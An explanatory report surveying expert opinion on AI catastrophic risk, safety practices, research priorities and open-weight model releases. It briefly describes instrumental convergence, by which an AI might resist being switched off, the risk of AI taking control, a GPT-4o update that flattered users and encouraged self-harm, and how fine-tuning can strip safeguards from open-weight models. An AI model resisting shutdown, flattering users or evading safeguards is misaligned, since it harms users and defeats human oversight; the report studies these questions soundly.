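Each expert also chose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so even the top choice got only about twice that. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

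They defined consensus only for two other sets of ratings, on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a majority had to match it exactly (the threshold is 60% in the main text and 50% in the supplement). Of the judgements about how vulnerable a particular group is to a particular risk, 81% met this definition when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% did when it was "moderately vulnerable".

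When rating severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Their priorities still differed clearly after discussion. The main text gives the final ratings but not how far the rankings moved between rounds, so the study can't show that discussion brought those priorities closer together.

The experts generally gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They saw users and the public as the most vulnerable. But some disagreed about whether to control what users do or what companies build and release. One expert, writing about discrimination, compared AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were held more responsible than users for knife crime, they would eventually make only blunt knives. Another thought responsibility belonged mainly with those "upstream", as with social media platforms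 that spread false information.

The knife comparison works only if AI has no aims of its own. The experts disagreed about this too when they commented on the risk that AI might pursue its own goals. Some expected AI with its own goals to cause serious harm and doubted that current safeguards would be enough. Others thought AI had no real goals and that any harm would come from the people who made or used it.

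### Tool or agent

Severin Field examined this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

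Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed with five of them, and the average rating in each group:

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
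| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The first figure, 77% (78% in Field's abstract), shows that most participants accept some professional duty of concern about catastrophic risks, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Field also found that 43% thought such risks were overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. They may think researchers should take catastrophes seriously while also thinking that public discussion exaggerates them.

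Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that the risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to favour more caution and to expect it to protect itself. To the first group, control mainly means an off switch and sensible rules for users. The second group doubts that the switch will work on a very capable system, and wants to solve that problem before anyone builds one.

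Many participants did not fit neatly into either cluster. The academics' ratings of the four statements about tools, switching off, self-preservation and overstated risks all averaged close to 3, the midpoint. More than half of all participants expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but only 7% said nobody should ever build AGI. Another 42% wanted it built "eventually, but not soon", 28% soon and 23% as fast as possible.

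### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. One of the ideas tested was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win chess games would both fail if somebody switched them off, so each might try to prevent that, even if nobody had designed it to value its own survival. Money and computing power would also help with almost any goal.

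According to Field's abstract, only 21% of participants had heard of this idea, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Participants who knew the safety concepts were more doubtful that people could control AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than they are, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

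There are several reasons to doubt that unfamiliarity explains much of the low concern:

- **The relationship is weak.** The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. For the statement that technical researchers should be concerned, the correlation was only 0.09.
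- **Safety researchers may produce much of it.** They know these terms from their work, and they are also much more worried than the other groups. Even a small group like that could create a weak correlation across the whole sample.
- **Reading about the risks changed little.** Field randomly gave participants one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved after any of them. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if people were unconcerned simply because they had not met the arguments, some should have changed their minds.
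- **The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion.** Participants who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). A sceptic could use this to argue that worry comes from not knowing enough about machine learning.

The sceptics also gave arguments in their written comments. One participant wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another objected to predicting human-level AI by extending a trend line. Only 27% of all participants thought existing methods could produce AGI, and someone who doubts that they could can understand instrumental convergence and still see no urgent danger. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had given the subject little thought gave the same median estimate of the risk as the whole sample.

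Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the difference, but expectations about the technology seem to matter more. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. New evidence about how advanced systems behave when people try to stop them might therefore change more minds than explaining the theory again. People with opposed expectations can still support some of the same precautions, as several authors with very different forecasts did in a joint essay.

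## Safety practices and research priorities that experts endorse together

Experts with very different expectations of AI endorse many of the same precautions. In a 2023 survey of 51 specialists, 50 agreed that companies should have outsiders audit powerful models before deployment. In 2025, more than 100 experts from eleven countries, including the United States and China, met and produced a shared list of research problems. Later that year, researchers who had written two opposed forecasts published eleven points on which they agreed.

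This is the strongest evidence that AI researchers share a goal. But organisers picked the members of each of these groups, and few of the statements mention the downsides of a precaution or who would enforce it.

### Fifty practices for AI companies

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits what companies trying to build AGI should do. They defined AGI as AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the experts (55%) responded.

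Respondents rated up to 50 statements that began "AGI labs should", 30 of which were mandatory. The researchers drew the statements from companies' existing or planned practices, published proposals and conversations with experts. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the questionnaire, or at most 22 seconds per statement.

The answers ran from "strongly disagree" (−2) through "neither agree nor disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (2). Suppose six people strongly agree with a statement, two somewhat agree, one takes neither side and one somewhat disagrees. The average is

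(6 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 − 1 × 1) / 10 = 1.3.

That is close to the real average across all 50 statements, 1.39. The researchers left "I don't know" answers out of the averages. These were the statements with the most and least support:

| What companies should do | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 1.9 |
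| Commission outside audits of a model before deployment | 1.8 |
| Restrict who can use a powerful model, and how | 1.8 |
| Hire outsiders to attack a model before deployment and expose its weaknesses (red teaming) | 1.8 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notify people whom the model will affect badly | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model before deployment | 0.7 |
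| Avoid deploying a model much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

In *New Survey*, a summary of their own results, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues describe a "broad consensus" on most of the statements. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and 5% disagreed. For each of the top five statements, 98% agreed.

A majority agreed with every statement except one, that companies should notify each other before deploying a powerful model. About 42% agreed with it, 13% disagreed, and the rest took neither side or didn't know. The statement that companies should avoid large jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16%. The survey did not collect reasons, so a low rating could mean that someone thought a practice harmful, useless or impossible to carry out.

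### The field or the guest list

Non-response cannot explain the agreement on the most popular practices. Even if all 41 people who didn't answer would have rejected outside audits, the 50 who supported them would still be a majority (54%) of the 92 invited, and few surveys of AI researchers would still show a majority under the same assumption.

The choice of those 92 people matters more. The researchers chose types of organisation, then specific organisations, then experts within them, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They looked for people with experience in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew.

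Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 12 worked for AI companies, 11 of them at Google DeepMind. Others came from organisations that study catastrophic risk. The researchers describe their 92 invitees as a large share of the leading experts in a small field. That is a reasonable description of AGI safety and governance in 2023, but not of machine learning as a whole. They suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and scholars who study technology and society.

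The wider field may well support many of the same practices. Seven in ten of the conference authors who took the AI Impacts survey later that year wanted more safety research. But that survey did not include these 50 statements, and a researcher who doubts that AGI is coming might see little point in special rules for companies trying to build it.

### Company staff and everyone else

Respondents from AI companies were the most supportive, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in think tanks and nonprofits and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues found the gaps between company staff and the other two groups statistically significant. However, their test pooled all the ratings, including dozens from each person, which may make the gaps look more certain than they are.

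The list included practices that companies already followed or had promised to follow, which may make it easier for their staff to support rules for their own employers.

Company staff were less enthusiastic than others about some of the more demanding statements. They rated pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities at 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 among other respondents. For notifying a government before deployment, they averaged 0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for people in think tanks and nonprofits.

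Company staff's support for safety doesn't seem limited to practices that leave their employers free to act. They were also the group most willing to let rivals examine their models, with an average of 1.2, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for think tanks and nonprofits. However, none of the differences between groups on single statements was statistically significant. With only 13 academics, one person switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the group's average by 0.3.

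### Agreement without a price

According to the statements, companies should set "appropriate" restrictions and pause if "sufficiently dangerous" abilities appear, but respondents did not have to say which restrictions were appropriate or how dangerous the abilities had to be. The statements also gave no dates, so one respondent could have meant that companies should start immediately, and another that they should start when AGI is close.

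The researchers suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement. They call that "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support. That is a fair defence of the survey as a first step, but the 98% figures don't show what respondents would give up for these practices, because nobody had to choose between, for example, an audit and a launch three months earlier.

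Some of the answers suggest that support falls as the demands grow. Assessing risks before deployment scored 1.9 on average, while repeating the assessment after every significant update scored 1.1, and assessing models that a company uses only internally scored 1.0. This may be partly because the extra assessments would take more time and money, but some respondents may also have thought them unnecessary. The average respondent still somewhat agreed with both of these extra assessments.

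At a workshop during the survey, 21 of the invited experts discussed obstacles to good practice. They pointed out that a company might sacrifice profit for safety only if its rivals did too, or might race because it feared a less responsible company would win. Competition law could prevent companies from working together, and a company that wrote down a risk might later have that document used against it in court. The survey would probably have found less agreement if its questions had included these obstacles, but we can't tell how much less from the 2023 answers.

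### What companies were doing in 2026

Another test is what companies do when safety requires real sacrifices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company received more than a C+.

The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share its concerns, so other experts might have graded more generously. The records of which tests each company ran depend less on the graders' opinions, but they do depend on the companies' honesty, since the institute could not check their claims. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its questionnaire.

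| Practice | Average rating, 2023 | What companies did by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 1.9 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented theirs in most detail; Meta did less and xAI left gaps; graders found little to assess at the other four |
| Outside audits | 1.8 | Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests |
| Pausing if a model is too dangerous | 1.6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges |
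| Rewards for people who report flaws | 1.5 | The three leading companies and Meta had programmes |
| Treating internal use like public release | 1.0 | Outsiders finished testing OpenAI's model only after many of its staff had begun using it |

The companies had adopted some of the most popular practices, but the leading ones had done much more than the rest. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a safety framework, a document that explains which risks a company watches for and how it will respond.

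An outside tester tries out the model, whereas an independent auditor can check whether the company's own tests were sound and whether it followed its own rules. Testers often depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for payment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests, and that it has the final say on what goes into its own safety reports. It added that METR, a testing organisation, had published its findings after such a review and had said that OpenAI's redactions did not change METR's conclusions.

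In the 2023 ratings, company staff were lukewarm about even notifying a government before deployment, but governments have since become more involved. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a US government centre test their models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. In August, companies reviewed a White House plan for vetting frontier models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary and that the government did not intend to publish the plan.

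Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

In December 2026, more than three years after the survey, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised the White House that they would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the same date. The promises are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors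 to finish.

Auditors may struggle to evaluate AI systems even with full access. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) raises similar doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Experts at the 2023 workshop had already named the lack of good evaluation criteria as an obstacle. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, companies can follow the recommended practice and still deploy an unsafe model.

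### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers are trying to improve those methods, and researchers from different countries have agreed on what needs work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated 8 May 2025, came from a conference held in Singapore that April. Its contributors included academics from American and Chinese universities, government officials, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

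The document divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** is about measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without stealing it.
- **Development** is about building systems that people can trust. Researchers have to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.
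- **Control** is about what happens after deployment. It includes monitoring systems, intervening when they misbehave, and helping society withstand the changes that AI brings.

If a model might help criminals break into computers, researchers in the first area would measure how much it helps, those in the second would try to build a model that refuses to help, and those in the third would look for ways to catch people who get around the refusal.

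Eight scientists drafted the text, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. They drew on existing research plans, including some by AI companies and the UK government's AI institute. Participants then commented over several rounds, and the drafters revised the text to highlight points of broad agreement. The contributors took part as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers or governments to anything. It also does not report how many people supported or opposed each item.

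The contributors limited the document to technical research and excluded research on AI policy, which probably made agreement easier. An American and a Chinese scientist can both want a reliable way to measure whether a model could help build a weapon, even if they disagree about which government should see the result or what should happen next. Someone who wants to halt frontier AI and someone who wants faster progress can also use the same measurement. The document acknowledges that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

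The contributors also look for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors would benefit from sharing what they learn. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. Such cooperation is easiest when the shared knowledge gives no company much of a competitive edge. The comparison is less helpful for decisions about holding back a profitable model, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

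Some experts took part in more than one of these exercises. At least four of the 33 named respondents to the 2023 survey contributed to the Singapore document. Two of them, Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, also graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. Agreement among the three exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

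### Two opposed forecasts

A joint essay from November 2025 is stronger evidence of agreement because its authors had become well known for disagreeing with each other. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. They thought this could soon lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

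The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but gradually, because people and institutions take time to adapt. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a jointly written essay in Asterisk, began with a workshop in July 2025. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote a first draft, and his co-authors rewrote it until it represented their views.

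Much of the agreement depends on what the authors call "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best people. It could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Despite the name of their scenario, the "AI 2027" authors gave strong AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Each estimate was two to four years later than the same author's estimate in April.

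Several of the eleven points are recommendations:

- Nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training.
- Governments should build up the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Companies should not keep rapid gains in AI capability secret.

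The authors agreed that nobody had yet solved alignment, or getting AI to follow human values, and that people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power. They also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, but did not want to force it into everything as fast as possible.

This comes close to the claim that AI should be deployed safely, intentionally and under control. It goes further than the 2023 survey in one respect, by proposing that transparency be a requirement rather than just good practice. But only six people wrote the essay, and they did not propose a limit on the speed of AI development or say how a government should punish a company that broke the rules.

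They could not settle several questions about more advanced AI:

| Question | "AI 2027" authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | From current methods, more likely than not within a decade | Through long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace |
| What happens if AI improves AI? | Capabilities grow very rapidly | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold it back |
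| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Yes for weaker systems, but probably not for superhuman ones | Yes |
| Will people hand important decisions to AI later? | Perhaps, after rigorous proof that it is safe | They expect people to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it |

By mid-2026, some of the shared predictions had held up better than others. The authors had expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and the Future of Life Institute describes benchmarks as increasingly saturated. They had also expected AI before strong AGI to be mostly a tool that could not work alone for long, but Anthropic's Mythos system was already finding unknown flaws in major operating systems and writing programs to exploit them without human guidance. Agreeing on what to do before strong AGI is less useful if people can't tell how close strong AGI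 is.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Shortly before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they doubted that anyone could combine the two forecasts. They think each forecast rests on its own account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes half of each could end up with contradictory beliefs. Many readers had tried to combine them, treating them as two ends of a scale. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong altogether and not just by a few years.

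The two sides also disagree about which questions divide them. A central question for Scott Alexander, another of the "AI 2027" authors, is whether AI will learn to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly mentioned this, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology and a better design would not remove them. The "AI 2027" authors ask them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and see their refusal as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such detailed scenarios only make sense to people who already share the other side's assumptions.

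This affects what each side means by careful deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it. Many steps separate a new model from its effects on society, and at each one a hospital, regulator or customer can refuse it or add safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast companies develop new models.

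If "AI 2027" is right, the most dangerous use of a model could happen inside the company that built it, as the model helps to create its successor. This internal use is also deployment, but no customer or hospital would have a chance to refuse it. Safeguards on public release would then come too late, which is why "AI 2027" focuses so much on what happens inside AI companies.

The joint essay did not bridge this gap, and its authors did not need it to, because an audit is useful whether strong AGI is five or fifty years away. Narayanan and Kapoor think shared policies matter more than shared beliefs, but they expect even the easy policies to be very hard to put into practice. If governments and companies can't carry those out, they argue, there is little hope for the more radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want.

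### Priorities among 59 safety leaders

People who believe AI poses serious risks can still disagree about what to do first. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, surveyed attendees before the event. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers.

The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, far above the usual estimates of conference authors, as one would expect from such a meeting. But individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

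The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems. Agreement was clearest on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 (73%) wanted more work on this.

They were divided over how much effort should go into the danger that AI itself might take control. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to 2 (much more), the average answer was −0.14. Respondents who saw an even chance of AGI arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on this problem, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

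When respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research. It ranked tenth of 14 options, behind advocacy, policy and US-China relations. The Singapore document covers only technical research, so these leaders would put most new resources into subjects it left out.

They may still have thought technical research was important, because the question was about extra resources and some may have felt that technical work already had a large share. Respondents may also have interpreted the earlier question about effort in different ways. Some may have assumed that more effort on one problem meant less on another, while others may have wanted more for everything. One critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

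In papers written for the summit, attendees also disagreed about how well alignment research was going. Some thought the problem might be solvable and that researchers had already reduced many of the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models became more capable. Some considered relying on AI to do the alignment research a workable strategy, while others doubted that it was any safer than building superintelligence and hoping it turned out well.

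## Publication, open models and military use

Researchers decide for themselves what to publish, which trained models to share and which projects to refuse. In a 2019 survey, most respondents wanted methods shared openly, but most also wanted research teams to discuss the ethics of risky work before publishing it. Nearly three-quarters opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons. Since then, open-weight models have led to a public dispute over sharing. Both sides say they want safety and control, but they disagree about who should have control.

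### What researchers thought in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) invited 3,030 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts had used in 2016, to take a survey. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities (80% against 68%), and a third were doctoral students.

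In the survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research prioritized more, about the same share as AI Impacts found in 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues described this research as making AI systems more robust, trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. They didn't say who the operator was, so a respondent could want more safety research and still object to many of the people who might use the results.

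Respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and international research bodies averaged above 2. The European Union scored 1.98, the United Nations 1.74, the US government 0.94 and the Chinese government 0.38. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies. Zhang and colleagues point out that the organisations researchers trusted most had little part in developing or managing AI.

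### Sharing research and reviewing it first

Each respondent also said how openly researchers should share three parts of their work, chosen at random from seven. On the scale, 3 meant researchers should be encouraged to share that part, 4 meant they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 meant they must share it every time.

| Part of the research | Average rating, 2019 |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.8 |
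| Results | 4.6 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.5 |
| Algorithms | 4.3 |
| Code | 3.7 |
| Training data | 3.5 |
| Trained model | 3.5 |

For the high-level description of methods, 84% chose "must be shared every time", compared with 22% for the trained model. Most of the others still favored sharing the model, with 31% of all respondents saying researchers need a very strong reason not to share it and 27% wanting to encourage sharing. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave trained models an average of 4.0, and those with one from North America gave 3.2, though each group had fewer than 50 people.

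Most respondents (59%) also agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of harmful effects, while 33% disagreed and 6% didn't know. The review would require a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors, and it could lead to decisions such as leaving part of the research unpublished. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to consider the resources this would take, including researchers' time.

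Someone can favour both openness and review. Most research would never need a review, and many reviews would end with the researchers publishing everything. If a review did find a problem, they could withhold the riskiest part and publish the rest. For example, a team with a voice-imitation system could publish its method and results but withhold the trained model. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It first published a paper and a smaller version, citing possible malicious uses, and released the full model eight months later.

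The survey supports this explanation. Respondents who knew more about safety research, or gave it a higher priority, were more likely to support review but did not want noticeably less sharing. This evidence is limited because the measure of sharing was an average over three randomly chosen parts of the research, which could hide a difference of opinion about sharing trained models.

Pre-publication review is a mild form of control, since authors can review their own work. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference went further and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them.

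### Why publishing weights is different

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains how publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) affects safety measures. Its 22 authors hold a wide range of views. They include Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who both warn of catastrophic risks; Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open models; and Shayne Longpre, who had signed a statement in defence of openness.

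They compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop offering such a model, but existing copies will still work.

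People who run their own copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, which a user can leave out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo that. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that customising a model with harmless data sometimes accidentally weakens its safeguards.

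The table shows who has each kind of control.

| Kind of control | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or refusing users | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Correcting a fault | The developer, for everyone at once | Each user, by installing an update |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer | Nobody |
| Examining the weights | The developer and anyone it allows | Anyone |
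| Keeping the same version in use | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could make the choice less stark. A model may then never learn the material, which would leave no hidden knowledge for further training to bring out. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. It is also unclear how well filtering could work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

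Developers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They give limited access first, watch for unexpected uses, and can still change their minds before publishing the weights.

### The case for openness

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in 2023. Its 1,821 signatories include well-known AI researchers such as Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Deborah Raji, Stella Biderman and Arvind Narayanan, along with journalists, entrepreneurs and government ministers.

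The signatories accept that criminals can abuse open models and badly prepared developers can misuse them. But they say this is also true of closed models, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the idea that tight private control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also fear that governments could concentrate power in a few companies by rushing into the wrong rules.

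The statement's signatories acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and call for a range of approaches, from open-source software to open science. They don't say that developers should publish the weights of every model, so a researcher could sign the statement and still want to keep a particular model closed. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the US government to use "great caution" when considering whether and how to regulate the publication of open models.

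The argument's most clearly supported point is that open weights allow outside scrutiny. Some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, which a chatbot's website doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues mention that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. With a closed model, they would have needed the developer's cooperation.

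Elizabeth Seger, a co-author of Casper and colleagues' paper, thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This argument does not depend on open models being safer. Open models would shift some control over AI from the developer to users. A hospital with its own copy can keep patients' data on its premises and doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw the model. A small language community can adapt a model that no large company would adapt for it.

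Some of the disagreement arises because people use "safety" to mean two different things. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* treats helping developers and users apply AI safely as separate from stopping malicious people from misusing it. The signatories, 30 economists and associated experts, think open models are generally good for the first, but they acknowledge a vigorous debate about whether wider access creates new risks of misuse.

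### The case for restriction

The main argument for restriction is the risk of malicious use. A company that sells access to a closed model can screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons work and close the accounts of users who send them. Nobody can do this for a model that users run on their own computers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the company has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for risks from cyberattacks, biology and misalignment. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

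The same test could still affect open models more than closed ones. If a closed model had a dangerous ability, its developer might be able to sell it with filters and monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't rely on either, and might have to remove the ability or withhold the weights.

Amodei disagrees with advocates of openness mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In software, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. In biology, though, Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone create a dangerous virus quickly, while protecting the public would take years even in the best case. He doesn't claim to know that attackers will have the advantage, and wants tests to settle such questions.

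Open-model advocates can reply that this shifts power to whoever runs the tests. A government or a group of large companies that sets the standard could keep competitors out. Supporters of testing can answer that without it, the developer alone decides whether to expose everyone else to an irreversible risk. The 2019 survey suggests that many researchers would be uneasy about either arrangement, since they put little trust in governments and only moderate trust in most Western technology companies.

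### The dispute in late 2026

The argument became much more heated in July 2026. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American models, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Many technology companies responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The companies concede that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They say closed models are not safe by default, because attackers can break into them and outsiders can't detect some of their failures. They add that relying on a few closed models means one failure could affect many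 users.

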